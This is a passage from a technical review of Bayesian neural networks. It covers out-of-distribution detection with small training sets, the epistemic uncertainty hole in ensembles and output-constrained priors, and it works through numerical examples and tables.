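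A large data set can still contain few relevant examples. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a case with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. At input 0 the label is a coin flip, and at input 1 it equals a hidden bit. If every training example has input 0, the exact epistemic uncertainty at input 1 stays at one bit however many examples there are, but a single example at input 1 removes it. Suppose instead that each training input has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being 1. A set of 1,000 examples then has a 90% chance of containing no example at input 1, so the expected uncertainty there is still 0.90 bits.

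### Detecting unfamiliar images after training on 5,000 or fewer

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) tested whether BNNs have an advantage when data are scarce. They trained a small convolutional network on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits, holding out a fifth for validation. The OOD images were clothing, characters from 50 alphabets, Japanese characters and printed letters. For CIFAR-10, they used 5,000 photographs and a larger network, ResNet18, pretrained on ImageNet. The OOD images there were house numbers, CIFAR-100 photographs, scenes and textures. The BNNs used mean-field variational inference, with 500 sets of weights drawn for each prediction.

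The four scores for ordinary networks were:

- the entropy of the class probabilities
- the largest logit, where a logit is a class's raw score before the softmax
- the distance from the image's logits to those of its $k$-th nearest training image
- a new class-conditional distance, which starts from the previous one, adds the distance to the closest class and subtracts the average distance to the other classes.

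The class-conditional distance is high for images that are both unfamiliar and ambiguous. If the nearest training images and the closest class are both at distance 1 and the other classes are at distance 9 on average, the score is 1 + 1 − 9 = −7. If these distances are 4, 4 and 6, the score is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2.

Each of the four scores has a Bayesian version. Entropy uses the averaged class probabilities, and the other three use expected logits (logits averaged over the posterior samples). A fifth Bayesian score, mutual information, has no counterpart for a single network.

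Expected logits reflect only some kinds of disagreement between samples. If two samples give logits of (8, 0) and (0, 8), the average is (4, 4), and the lower maximum indicates uncertainty. But samples of (8, 0) and (2, 0) average to (5, 0), the same as if both had given (5, 0).

The table shows the AUROC averaged over the four OOD sets, with the ordinary network first and the BNN second.

| Score | 500 digits | 1,000 digits | 5,000 digits | 5,000 photographs |
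|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.47 / 0.86 | 0.73 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.91 |
| Largest logit | 0.41 / 0.89 | 0.50 / 0.94 | 0.76 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.93 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.82 / 0.81 |
| Class-conditional distance | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.91 |
| Mutual information | – / 0.87 | – / 0.90 | – / 0.95 | – / 0.69 |

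The Bayesian class-conditional distance was the best score overall on digits, and the largest expected logit was best on photographs. With 1,000 digits, a threshold that caught 95% of the OOD images also flagged 20% of the familiar digits when the distance was Bayesian and 45% when it was ordinary. For the largest logit on photographs, the Bayesian version flagged 28% of the familiar images and the ordinary version flagged 33%.

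The biggest gaps arise because the ordinary network performed so badly. When it was trained on 500 digits and its largest logit was used to tell digits from the characters from 50 alphabets, the AUROC was 0.06, so it was nearly always more confident about those characters than about digits. It also classified only 84.2% of digits correctly, compared with 92.6% for the BNN. Raina and Schmah describe its training as approximately maximum likelihood, which uses no prior. The comparison doesn't include a MAP solution or a deep ensemble, so we can't tell how much of the BNN's gain came from the prior and how much from averaging.

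For entropy and the largest logit, the Bayesian network's advantage shrinks as the number of training digits grows. With the plain nearest-neighbour distance, it has little advantage at any size, and with 500 digits the ordinary network was better on two of the four OOD sets. On photographs, the Bayesian network improves no score by more than about 0.02. Both networks started from ImageNet weights there, so the ordinary one also had useful prior knowledge.

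Mutual information, the only one of these scores that directly measures disagreement, worked well on digits but poorly on photographs, with an AUROC of only 0.56 on textures. Raina and Schmah attribute the poor result to using a simple Gaussian prior for photographs instead of the mixture of two Gaussians they used for digits. The network and its starting weights also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the prior's effect. For digits, they also multiplied the divergence from the prior by 0.1 during training, which weakened the prior's influence.

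### Are classifiers less certain outside a small data set?

Grefsrud and colleagues trained classifiers on artificial data whose true class probabilities they knew. Each example was a point in the plane, and the two classes differed in how far their points typically lay from the origin. They made two such data sets and trained on 250 to 10,000 points, most within 20 or 30 units of the origin. They then tested the classifiers on points 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units away.

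They compared four neural methods with two other Bayesian models, a GP classifier and a Dirichlet process mixture. The mixture describes the inputs and labels together as clusters, and the data influence how many clusters there are. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the estimated class probability.

| Method | Class probability outside the data | Uncertainty there | Effect of more training data |
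|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU ensembles and dropout | Near 1 | Near 0 | Almost none |
| Gaussian process | About 0.5 | High | Uncertainty falls |
| Dirichlet process mixture | About 0.5 with few data | High | Probability drifts towards 1 |

The ReLU networks' predictions outside the data were therefore as confident after 250 training examples as after 10,000, apart from one noisy ensemble result. All the methods were fairly well calibrated where data were plentiful, so a calibration test on familiar data would not have revealed the problem. The fourth neural method, evidential deep learning, trains one network to output a distribution over class probabilities. Its uncertainty on familiar data rose as the training set grew.

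The GP's uncertainty fell with more data because the fitted kernel had a smaller output variance. Grefsrud and colleagues suspect that numerical errors caused the drift in the mixture model.

An extreme probability far from the data may be right here. At a distance of 100, the formulas that generated the data make one class more than a billion times as likely as the other. But the networks had no training examples there, so the data didn't support their near-zero uncertainty.

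A further test with two identical classes is more informative, because the right probability is then 0.5 everywhere. Outside the data, the probabilities from ensembles and dropout varied widely with the training settings and the direction from the origin. Evidential learning could give 0.5, but with almost no uncertainty. The GP also gave about 0.5, but its fitted output variance approached zero as data were added, and its uncertainty vanished everywhere. Only the mixture model gave about 0.5 with a standard deviation near 0.29, which is what its flat prior implies where there are no data.

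Replacing ReLU with tanh, whose output is bounded, sometimes raised the uncertainty outside the training data without reducing accuracy. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their three data sets, and they did not test HMC or variational inference.

### The epistemic uncertainty hole

*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, by Mohammed Fellaji and Frédéric Pennerath, reports that disagreement between the networks in an ensemble can be lowest when data are scarcest. They trained ensembles of ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and measured disagreement on test photographs as mutual information. More data reduced it above about 1,000 training images, as expected, but increased it below that. With the smallest training sets, mutual information was also about the same for misclassified and correctly classified photographs, so it gave no warning of errors.

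Fellaji and Pennerath then varied the width of fully connected networks together with the amount of data, using both ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. On CIFAR-10, wide networks trained on few images had low mutual information, although they had expected this combination to give the highest. Accuracy did not fall as the networks got wider. But when they used mutual information to detect house numbers, the AUROC for large networks with little data was below 0.5, worse than guessing. They could not explain why it was also below 0.5 for small networks with a lot of data.

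Networks trained on few examples can still agree with each other. If ten networks each give every one of ten classes a probability of 10%, the mutual information is zero, as it was for the blurred picture of a cat or a dog. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) attributes the hole at small sample sizes to this agreement, which depends mostly on the prior or the penalty used in training.

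Their remedy, the conflictual loss, makes each member of an ensemble slightly favour a different class, as if it had seen one fake example of that class for every 20 real examples. On CIFAR-10, moving to the next larger training set reduced mutual information in 98% of cases with this loss, compared with 42% for an ordinary ensemble. The average AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.74 on CIFAR-10 but fell from 0.88 to 0.86 on MNIST, so making mutual information fall as training data grows does not reliably improve detection. Ensembles of ReLU networks trained with this loss were also overconfident in tests by Grefsrud and colleagues.

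Is the approximation to blame? Fellaji and colleagues proved that for the exact posterior, a new example reduces mutual information on average. Let $Y$ be the output at a test input, $Y'$ the output of the new training example and $w$ the weights. Since $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent once $w$ is known,

$$I(Y; w \mid D) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[I(Y; w \mid D, Y')\bigr] = I(Y; Y' \mid D) \ge 0.$$

They conclude that a poor approximation must have caused the hole. That doesn't quite follow, because the average is over outputs drawn from the model's predictive distribution, and the real labels may be improbable under that distribution. For example, suppose the posterior gives one function a probability of 99% and another 1%, and the next observation is 99 times as probable under the second. The posterior is then evenly split, so the exact epistemic uncertainty has risen. A badly chosen prior could therefore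 produce a hole even with exact inference.

The claim that larger networks should be more uncertain has less support. It holds in a linear model where every extra weight adds its own prior variance, but not necessarily under the usual prior for wide networks, which keeps the output's prior variance about the same at any width.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes that a wide network already averages over many internal parts. An ensemble of wide networks would then resemble an ensemble of ensembles, whose members disagree less because each is itself an average. If each member averaged 12 independent networks, for example, the variance between members would be 1/12 of the variance between single networks. Kirsch extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network and recovered much of the missing disagreement. This supports the idea but, as Kirsch acknowledges, doesn't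 prove that implicit averaging causes the effect. It also doesn't explain why disagreement grows over the first 1,000 images.

Kirsch also found that on MNIST, wider networks had lower mutual information but slightly better AUROC. Mutual information fell for both digits and clothing, but the images mostly kept their order by this measure. A threshold chosen for a narrow network could therefore miss unfamiliar images if reused for a wide one.

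Young's analysis shows that disagreement between ensemble members can depend on how they were trained. In a linear model that fits its training data exactly, the variance between members at an input $x_*$ is $\alpha^2 \lVert P x_* \rVert^2$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the random starting weights and $P$ projects onto the directions that the training inputs don't constrain. Doubling $\alpha$ therefore quadruples the variance even when the training data stay the same. The variance matches that of the exact posterior only if $\alpha$ equals the prior's standard deviation.

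The hole does not appear in every study. In *Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), epistemic uncertainty rose as the number of training samples fell. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) reports a pattern closer to the hole. Its image classifier was overconfident when trained on the smallest sets, and epistemic uncertainty jumped when the training set reached around 2,000 to 10,000 images.

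### Why weights can stay uncertain with unlimited data

Disagreement between outputs can underestimate uncertainty, but the spread of the weights is not a safe substitute. Rügamer (2026) shows in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* that weights can remain uncertain even when unlimited data have fully determined the function.

One reason is that swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged. Another is that the network may have more units than it needs. Suppose the true function is $4\max(0, x)$, which needs only one hidden unit, but the network has two. In the table, each unit's incoming weight equals its outgoing weight.

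| Weights of unit 1 | Weights of unit 2 | Function | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0, 0 | $4\max(0,x)$ | 8 |
| $\sqrt3$, $\sqrt3$ | 1, 1 | $(3+1)\max(0,x)$ | 8 |
| $\sqrt2$, $\sqrt2$ | $\sqrt2$, $\sqrt2$ | $(2+2)\max(0,x)$ | 8 |

These networks have the same likelihood because they compute the same function. They also have the same density under a Gaussian prior, which depends only on the sum of squared weights, and that sum is the same for all of them. The posterior therefore remains spread over all the ways of dividing the function among the units. Rügamer shows that, for a fixed assignment of units, the shares follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $(p+1)/2$, where $p$ is the number of inputs. In this example $p = 1$, so the first unit's share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

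Rügamer checked the theory on artificial regression data from a network with five hidden units, fitting networks of 5 to 40 units to between 64 and 16,384 examples. In the five-unit network, the predictions converged to the true function. The total variance of the weights across all orderings of the units stayed constant, but the variance within a single ordering vanished. Sampling chains rarely moved between orderings, so pooling several chains can change the measured weight variance. In wider networks, the shares closely followed the predicted distribution.

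We therefore can't tell from a large weight variance whether the predictions are uncertain; we have to compare the outputs. In the earlier network $f(x) = b + v\max(0, x)$, training examples with only negative inputs leave $v$ at its prior variance, so the output at $x = 6$ is very uncertain. In Rügamer's example the weights vary just as freely, but the output at $x = 6$ is always 24.

The distinction matters for methods that use the weights directly. For example, when a network learns tasks in sequence, some methods protect the weights that seem most important to earlier tasks. Rügamer found that redundant units distorted these estimates of importance and made the updates too restrictive. The proofs cover ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a Gaussian prior. Deeper networks have further redundancies that the theory doesn't describe.

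### Which of these results concern the exact posterior?

Young's one-bit example, Rügamer's theorem and the calculation of the prior's share in the Gaussian example are all about exact posteriors. So is the proof that new data reduce mutual information on average, provided the model's expectations about those data are right.

The evidence from image classifiers comes from approximate Bayesian inference. Raina and Schmah used a mean-field posterior, and the experiments on the hole used ensembles and dropout. Grefsrud and colleagues also used approximate methods when they found overconfidence in ReLU networks, and their GP and mixture results come from different models with different priors.

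It is therefore unknown whether the exact posterior of an image classifier has an epistemic uncertainty hole. HMC could help answer this with a manageable amount of computation, because a step with 500 images takes about one-eightieth as much as a step with the same network and the 40,960 photographs in the large HMC study.

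## How can a rule about outputs be written into the prior?

A designer can multiply the ordinary prior over weights by a score that is high when a network satisfies the rule and low when it violates it. In regions without training examples, this score can strongly influence which functions the posterior contains. But a computer can only evaluate the score at a limited number of inputs, and the score never reaches zero, so the resulting prior makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

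*Output-Constrained Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yang, Lorch and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach, and *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yang, Lorch and colleagues, 2020) revised and extended it. The result is called an output-constrained BNN (OC-BNN). A doctor who knows that a patient with a mean blood pressure below 65 needs treatment can state that rule directly, without translating it into weights.

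### Positive, negative and probabilistic constraints

An output constraint consists of a constrained region of inputs and, for each input $x$ in that region, a set of outputs $C_y(x)$. A positive constraint requires the output to be in this set, and a negative constraint requires it to be outside. The blood-pressure rule is positive, while a rule against predicting a shoulder angle beyond the joint's range is negative. The constrained region can also be the whole input space, as in the rule $xy \ge 0$, which forbids the input and output from having opposite signs.

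Replacing the set with its complement turns any positive constraint into a negative one. Yang and colleagues keep both forms because an expert usually knows only one of them, and because positive constraints tend to carry more information.

Because a BNN gives a distribution of outputs, they also define how much violation to tolerate. A BNN $\epsilon$-satisfies a constraint if, at every input $x$ in the constrained region,

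$$P(\text{output at } x \text{ obeys the rule}) \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, at least 95% of the predictive mass must satisfy the constraint at each input. A hard constraint has $\epsilon = 0$. The 2020 paper applies this test to the prior predictive, before any data are seen, whereas the 2019 paper stated its goal for the posterior predictive. The two can differ because training data may raise the probability of functions that the prior made improbable.

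The answer also depends on whether "output" includes measurement noise. Suppose a rule forbids outputs between 1 and 2.5, a function has the value 2.6, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The function obeys the rule, but about 16% of its noisy outputs break it.

A probabilistic constraint specifies a distribution of outputs $\mathcal{D}_y(x)$ instead of a set. For example, it could require an applicant's probability of being hired to equal their skill score, which is between 0 and 1, regardless of their group. The BNN $\epsilon$-satisfies the constraint if the divergence between its predictive distribution and $\mathcal{D}_y(x)$ is at most $\epsilon$. If the skill score is 0.8 and the BNN gives a hiring probability of 0.5, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.22. A NeurIPS (2020) reviewer of *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks* noted that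 $\epsilon$ means different things in the two tests, since a divergence can be greater than 1.

### From a rule to a prior

Let $f_w(x)$ be the output of the network with weights $w$. The designer chooses a score $p_g(y \mid x)$ that is high for outputs $y$ that obey the rule at $x$. For a probabilistic constraint, the score is the density or probability that $\mathcal{D}_y(x)$ assigns to $y$. The designer treats different inputs as independent, so the score of a whole function is the product of the scores of its outputs at all inputs in the region.

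There are usually infinitely many of these inputs, so Yang and colleagues draw $T$ of them before inference starts, for instance uniformly. The constrained prior is then

$$p_C(w) \propto p_f(w) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_g\bigl(f_w(x^{(t)}) \mid x^{(t)}\bigr),$$

where $p_f(w)$ is the usual Gaussian prior. Combining it with the training data gives

$$\log p_C(w \mid D) = \log p(D \mid w) + \log p_f(w) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_g\bigl(f_w(x^{(t)}) \mid x^{(t)}\bigr) + \text{constant}.$$

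Each sampled input therefore works much like an extra training example that has a rule instead of a label. HMC, SVGD and variational inference can replace the old prior with the new one, which doesn't need to be normalised. In the 2019 experiments, HMC typically worked better with smaller steps once the score was included. To combine several rules, the designer multiplies their scores, which assumes that the rules are independent.

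A rule about outputs in one region can also change predictions outside it. The three posterior samples of the small network $f(x) = b + v \cdot \max(0, x)$ gave 12.0, 7.1 and 1.9 at $x = 6$. Suppose a new rule forbids outputs above 10 for inputs between 5 and 7, and the one sampled input is 6. Sample A, which gave 12.0, now has almost no weight, so the mean at $x = 6$ falls from 7.0 to 4.5 and the standard deviation from 4.12 to 2.6. The predictions also change at $x = 3$, where the rule doesn't apply, because the score acts on whole functions. Sample A's prediction of 6.0 there loses almost all its weight too. A NeurIPS reviewer noticed something similar in one of the paper's plots, where the class required inside a rectangle also spread beyond it.

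### Scores for different kinds of rule

If an expert knows one or more values that the output should be close to, the score can be a mixture of Gaussians:

$$p_g(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_k\, \mathcal{N}(y;\, y_k, \sigma_C^2).$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_K$ are the permitted values, the mixing weights $\omega_k$ add up to 1, and a smaller $\sigma_C$ makes the rule stricter. Suppose the permitted values are 0.5 and 3, with equal mixing weights. An output of 1.75, halfway between them, scores 9% as much as an output of 3 when $\sigma_C = 0.5$, and less than 0.001% as much when $\sigma_C = 0.25$.

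For classification, the score is a Dirichlet density, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities:

$$p_g(p_1, \dots, p_K \mid x) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i^{\alpha_i - 1}.$$

The parameter $\alpha_i$ is larger for permitted classes than for the others. In a three-class example, Yang and colleagues used 10 for the required class and 1.5 for each of the other two. A network that gives the required class a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest equally then scores about 1,100 times as much as one that gives every class a third. But it scores more than twice as much as a network that gives the required class 0.98, because the density peaks at 0.9. Setting the parameter below 1 for the forbidden classes removes this peak, so the score keeps rising as the network becomes more certain. The 2019 paper used 0.01 for the forbidden class in its clinical task. The parameters therefore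 affect both which class the network predicts and how confident it becomes.

For a negative constraint in regression, the designer describes the forbidden outputs by inequalities $g_i(x, y) \le 0$ that all hold when the output breaks the rule. The negative-exponential score is

$$p_g(y \mid x) \propto \exp\Bigl(-\gamma \prod_{i} \sigma(g_i(x, y))\Bigr),$$

$$\sigma(z) = \tfrac14\bigl(\tanh(-\tau_0 z) + 1\bigr)\bigl(\tanh(-\tau_1 z) + 1\bigr).$$

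The function $\sigma$ is a smooth indicator, close to 1 when $z$ is well below zero and close to 0 when $z$ is well above it. The number $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty.

### A worked example: no outputs between 1 and 2.5

An output is in the forbidden band if $1 - y \le 0$ and $y - 2.5 \le 0$. The table uses $\tau_0 = 15$ and $\tau_1 = 2$, as Yang and colleagues did, and an illustrative $\gamma$ of 10.

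| Output $y$ | Indicator for $y \ge 1$ | Indicator for $y \le 2.5$ | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.907 | 0.0001 |
| 2.4 | 0.996 | 0.570 | 0.568 | 0.003 |
| 2.5 | 0.998 | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.08 |
| 2.6 | 0.998 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.00 |

At 1.75, both inequalities have $z = -0.75$. The steep tanh is almost exactly 1 and the gentle one is $\tanh(1.5) = 0.905$, so each indicator is $\tfrac14 \times 2 \times 1.905 = 0.953$. The product of the two indicators is 0.907, so the weight is $\exp(-10 \times 0.907)$, or about 0.0001. At 3, the second inequality fails, so its indicator is almost zero and the weight is about 1.

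The steep tanh makes a fairly sharp edge at the boundary. Alone, it would be almost flat inside the band, leaving gradient-based methods little slope to follow in moving a forbidden output, so the gentle tanh adds one. At $y = 2.2$, the product falls by about 0.7 per unit as the output moves up towards the boundary, compared with 0.004 if the indicators used only the steep tanh.

In several of their experiments, Yang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10,000. This penalises violations heavily, but it also penalises permitted outputs near the boundary. For the band above, the weight reaches one half only at an output of about 2.77. One of their examples permitted only outputs between 2.5 and 3. With $\gamma$ at 10,000, an output of 2.65 at a sampled input has less than a trillionth of the weight of an output in the middle of that gap, although the rule permits both equally. Some of the drop in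 uncertainty in a narrow gap therefore comes from the shape of the score.

The number of sampled inputs also affects how strong the prior is. Suppose a function gives 1.75 at a tenth of the sampled inputs and obeys the rule elsewhere. With $\gamma = 10$, the product of its scores is about $10^{-4}$ with ten sampled inputs and $10^{-39}$ with 100. The 2019 version averaged the penalty over the sampled inputs instead. With the same indicator, averaging gives this function a weight of 0.40 in both cases. Averaging separates the strength of the rule from the number of inputs, but it is lenient towards functions that break the rule in only a small part of the region. (The 2019 indicator also left out the factor of ¼, so the same $\gamma$ was stricter there.)

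### Learning the prior once and reusing it

The constrained prior requires the score to be recalculated throughout inference. Yang and colleagues also propose an amortised version, which a designer trains once and can then use with any number of data sets. It is an independent Gaussian for each weight. Its means and standard deviations, written together as $\lambda$, are adjusted to make as much of the predictive mass as possible obey the rule:

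$$\lambda^* = \arg\max_\lambda \; P_\lambda(\text{output at } x \text{ obeys the rule}),$$

with the inputs $x$ sampled from the constrained region during training. For a probabilistic constraint, the training minimises the divergence from $\mathcal{D}_y(x)$ instead.

To calculate this probability, they use the same linear approximation as linearised Laplace, which makes the output at each input approximately Gaussian. They give formulas for regression and two-class problems. If the output at some input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it has an 85% probability of avoiding the band between 1 and 2.5. Halving the standard deviation raises this to about 98%, as does moving the mean to −1 or increasing the standard deviation to 30. These priors represent very different levels of uncertainty, and the objective has no term that keeps the prior close to an ordinary one.

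The starting values and the length of training therefore matter. Yang and colleagues started from means of 0 and variances of 1 and trained for 50 or 125 epochs. In one application they also shrank the learned variances by a factor of 30 to 40 before using the prior. The rule in that application covered all possible inputs, but the training inputs came only from the convex hull of the data (the smallest convex region containing all the data points), so the rule was never checked outside that region during training.

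### What does it mean for a BNN to respect a rule?

A rule about outputs can apply to the posterior mean, to the predictive mass at each input, or to whole sampled functions. A BNN can satisfy the rule in one of these senses and violate it in the others.

The rule can apply to the posterior mean, so that the average prediction obeys it at every input in the region. Wicker, Patane and colleagues call a version of this "decision robustness" in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), because a regression system that minimises squared error would act on the mean.

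$\epsilon$-satisfaction means that, at every input taken separately, at least $1 - \epsilon$ of the predictive mass falls on outputs the rule allows.

**Whole functions.** A large share of sampled functions obey at every input in the region. If $R$ is the region and $S$ is the set of permitted outputs, this share is

$$P_{\text{safe}} = P_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\bigl(f_w(x) \in S \text{ for all } x \in R\bigr).$$

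*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) uses this definition, and Wicker and colleagues call it probabilistic robustness.

The last two differ in the order of "for all inputs" and "probability". If 100 equally weighted functions each break the rule at a different one of 100 inputs, the probability of a violation is 1% at every input. The BNN then passes the test at each input with $\epsilon = 0.01$, even though none of the functions obeys the rule everywhere. The probability would also be 1% at every input if one function broke the rule at all of them and the other 99 never did.

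| How the violations are distributed | Violation at each input | Functions that obey at all 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Each function breaks the rule at a different input | 1% | 0 of 100 |
| Violations occur independently | 1% | about 37 of 100 |
| One function breaks the rule at every input | 1% | 99 of 100 |

With $N$ inputs, the share of functions that satisfy the rule at all of them is at least $1 - N\epsilon$. If $\epsilon = 0.01$, this guarantees 90% for ten inputs but nothing for 100 or more. Conversely, if 99% of functions satisfy the rule at every input, then at least 99% of the mass satisfies it at each input, provided the rule applies to the functions without noise.

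The mean can break the rule even if every function satisfies it. If half of the functions pass below the forbidden band with an output of 0.5 and half pass above it with an output of 3, the mean is 1.75, in the middle of the band. This can't happen if the permitted outputs form a single interval, because an average of points in an interval stays in it. But a few functions that break the rule by a wide margin can still pull the mean outside the interval. If 99 functions predict a body weight of 5 kg and one predicts −1,000 kg, the mean is about −5 kg.

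The mean can also satisfy the rule when some samples violate it, as with the toddler's weight, where one of the three samples was negative. This might be acceptable in a system that acts only on the mean. But a system that simulates how a patient's readings change over several hours from a single sampled function would need that whole function to satisfy the rule.

Researchers must therefore report which meaning they tested. In their 2019 paper, Yang and colleagues counted violations using the posterior mean in the clinical task and the predictive mass in the human motion task, so the two violation figures don't measure the same thing.

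The product score comes closest to the whole-function meaning. In the example with 100 functions, it multiplies each function's weight by about 0.0001 if the violations are as deep as 1.75, while the averaged version with the same $\gamma$ multiplies it by 0.91. But the posterior depends only on relative weights, so if no other functions fit the data, lowering all 100 weights by the same factor leaves it unchanged.

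### Why the score is soft

No function gets a score of exactly zero, so a good enough fit to the data can outweigh a violation. With $\gamma = 10$, an output of 1.75 at one sampled input lowers the log posterior by about 9.1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, missing one training example by 0.43 lowers it by the same amount, so a function that violates the rule but fits that example perfectly can be as probable as one that satisfies the rule but misses the example. With $\gamma = 10{,}000$, the miss would have to be about 13.5 to offset the violation.

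Setting the score to zero for every violation would turn the rule into a hard constraint, at least at the sampled inputs. But the log prior would be minus infinity for forbidden weights, so no gradient would lead a sampler or optimiser back to permitted ones. Yang and colleagues consider such priors possible in theory but numerically unstable, especially for methods that use gradients. They suggest instead running inference first and then discarding samples that break the rule.

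A NeurIPS reviewer described both versions of the prior as essentially regularisation and objected that neither guarantees a given $\epsilon$. The reviewer asked for an upper bound on $\epsilon$. Without one, the definition is only a goal, and a designer can set $\gamma$ but has to measure the violation afterwards.

An advantage of soft rules is that training data can overrule them if the expert is wrong. But where there are no data, which is where rules are most useful, a wrong rule can produce confident wrong predictions, and the posterior has little evidence to correct them. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) lets a BNN learn a separate tolerance for each rule, instead of having it set by hand. So far the method handles only linear equalities, so it doesn't cover forbidden bands.

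### Between the sampled inputs

The score depends only on a function's outputs at the sampled inputs, so a function can score perfectly and still break the rule between them. For example, suppose the rule forbids outputs between 1 and 2.5 for all inputs between 0 and 1, and a network outputs 0.5 at one sampled input and 3 at the next. Both outputs are permitted, but a network with continuous activations computes a continuous function, so its output must cross the forbidden band somewhere between the two inputs.

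The ordinary weight prior offers some protection by making sharp changes improbable. In their small examples, Yang and colleagues used hidden units with the activation $\exp(-z^2)$ and a standard normal prior on each weight. Suppose one unit produces a bump exactly halfway between two sampled inputs. To have almost no effect on the score, the bump must fall to, say, 1% of its height at those inputs. If the inputs are 2 apart, this requires an incoming weight of about 2.1, which has a tenth of the prior density of a zero weight. If they are 0.5 apart, the weight must be about 8.6, and its prior density is about $10^{16}$ times smaller than that of a zero weight. Closely spaced inputs therefore make such bumps very improbable, unless the training data strongly favour them.

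Researchers who constrain Gaussian processes have studied the same problem for longer, and they call the sampled inputs virtual points. *A Survey of Constrained Gaussian Process Regression* (Swiler, Gulian and colleagues, 2020) explains that a rule for a continuous region amounts to infinitely many constraints, and that it is unclear how many virtual points are enough for a chosen level of confidence. *Gaussian Processes with Linear Operator Inequality Constraints* (Agrell, 2019) notes that the number depends on the smoothness of the kernel. Agrell's method finds the input where the rule is least likely to hold, adds a virtual point there and repeats this until the lowest probability reaches a target. In the paper's experiments, a modest number of points was typically enough. But the target applies to each input separately, so reaching 99% doesn't ensure that 99% of functions obey the rule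 across the whole region.

The inputs for an OC-BNN could be chosen in a similar way. Yang and colleagues say that other sampling techniques could replace uniform sampling, but their basic method fixes the inputs before it is known where the posterior will break the rule.

### How many inputs are enough?

A grid with ten values per input variable has 100 points for two variables and 100 million for eight. Random sampling avoids the grid but can easily miss a violation that occupies a small part of the region. The table assumes that inputs are drawn uniformly and that the violation covers a tenth of the region's width along every variable.

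| Input variables | Share of the region | Chance that 50 inputs all miss it | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 2 | 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 8 | 0.000001% | almost 100% | 300 million |

The motion task in the 2019 paper had 12 input variables and used 50 sampled inputs. Yang and colleagues argue that sampling is manageable at the dimensions they tested because the input space is much smaller than the weight space. This is plausible for violations that depend on only one or two variables. If a network breaks a rule whenever blood pressure is in the lowest tenth of its range, the violation covers 10% of the region regardless of the number of other variables. Small, isolated violations are much harder to find. For Gaussian processes, *Fast Gaussian Processes under Monotonicity Constraints* (Zhang, Everink and Jørgensen,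 2025) reports that the number of virtual points grows drastically in high dimensions.

Some Gaussian-process methods avoid virtual points by building functions from simple pieces. *Sequential construction and dimension reduction of Gaussian processes under constraints* (2020) describes piecewise linear versions in which every sample stays within its bounds everywhere, because a function that is within the bounds at both ends of a straight segment is also within them in between. But with $M$ grid points along each of $d$ variables, the method needs about $M^d$ coefficients, so the computation again grows exponentially with dimension.

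Checking a finished OC-BNN involves the same difficulty. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) points out that deciding whether even one sampled network obeys a rule throughout a region is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is efficient in every case. Testing the network at random inputs is much easier, but it can miss the same small violations that the prior failed to prevent.

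## Do the posterior samples keep to the rule where data are missing?

In small simulated problems, nearly all posterior samples under a constrained prior obeyed the rule where there were no training data. The constrained prior also sharply reduced violations on real data, but most of those tests used averaged predictions instead of whole sampled functions. In a task about arm movements, violations almost disappeared but the predictions became clearly worse.

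### Three training points with a rule on each side

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct experiment in their 2019 paper. They trained a network with one hidden layer of ten radial units, each computing $\exp(-z^2)$, on only three examples. The rules applied only to inputs from −5 to −3 and from 3 to 5, away from the examples. After 10,000 burn-in iterations of HMC, they collected 1,000 samples, one every ten iterations.

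They used the same three examples for a positive and a negative version of the rule.

| Inputs | Positive version: output close to | Negative version: output between |
|---|---|---|
| −5 to −3 | $-x + 5$ | $-x + 2$ and $-x + 7$ |
| 3 to 5 | $x + 5$ | $x + 2$ and $x + 7$ |

At $x = 4$, the positive version of the rule specifies an output of about 9, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The negative version allows anything from 6 to 11. In the plots, the OC-BNN follows the rule in both versions and still fits the three examples. In the positive version, its uncertainty near the examples is about the same as an ordinary BNN's.

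The rule had to move the functions a long way. Under the ordinary prior, with a standard normal on every weight, the network's output at $x = 4$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.5, so an output of 9 is six standard deviations from the mean. But the positive version is close to ordinary regression, because each sampled input acts like a training example with a known label. The negative version is a better test because it gives the network no target, only a band five units wide to stay in.

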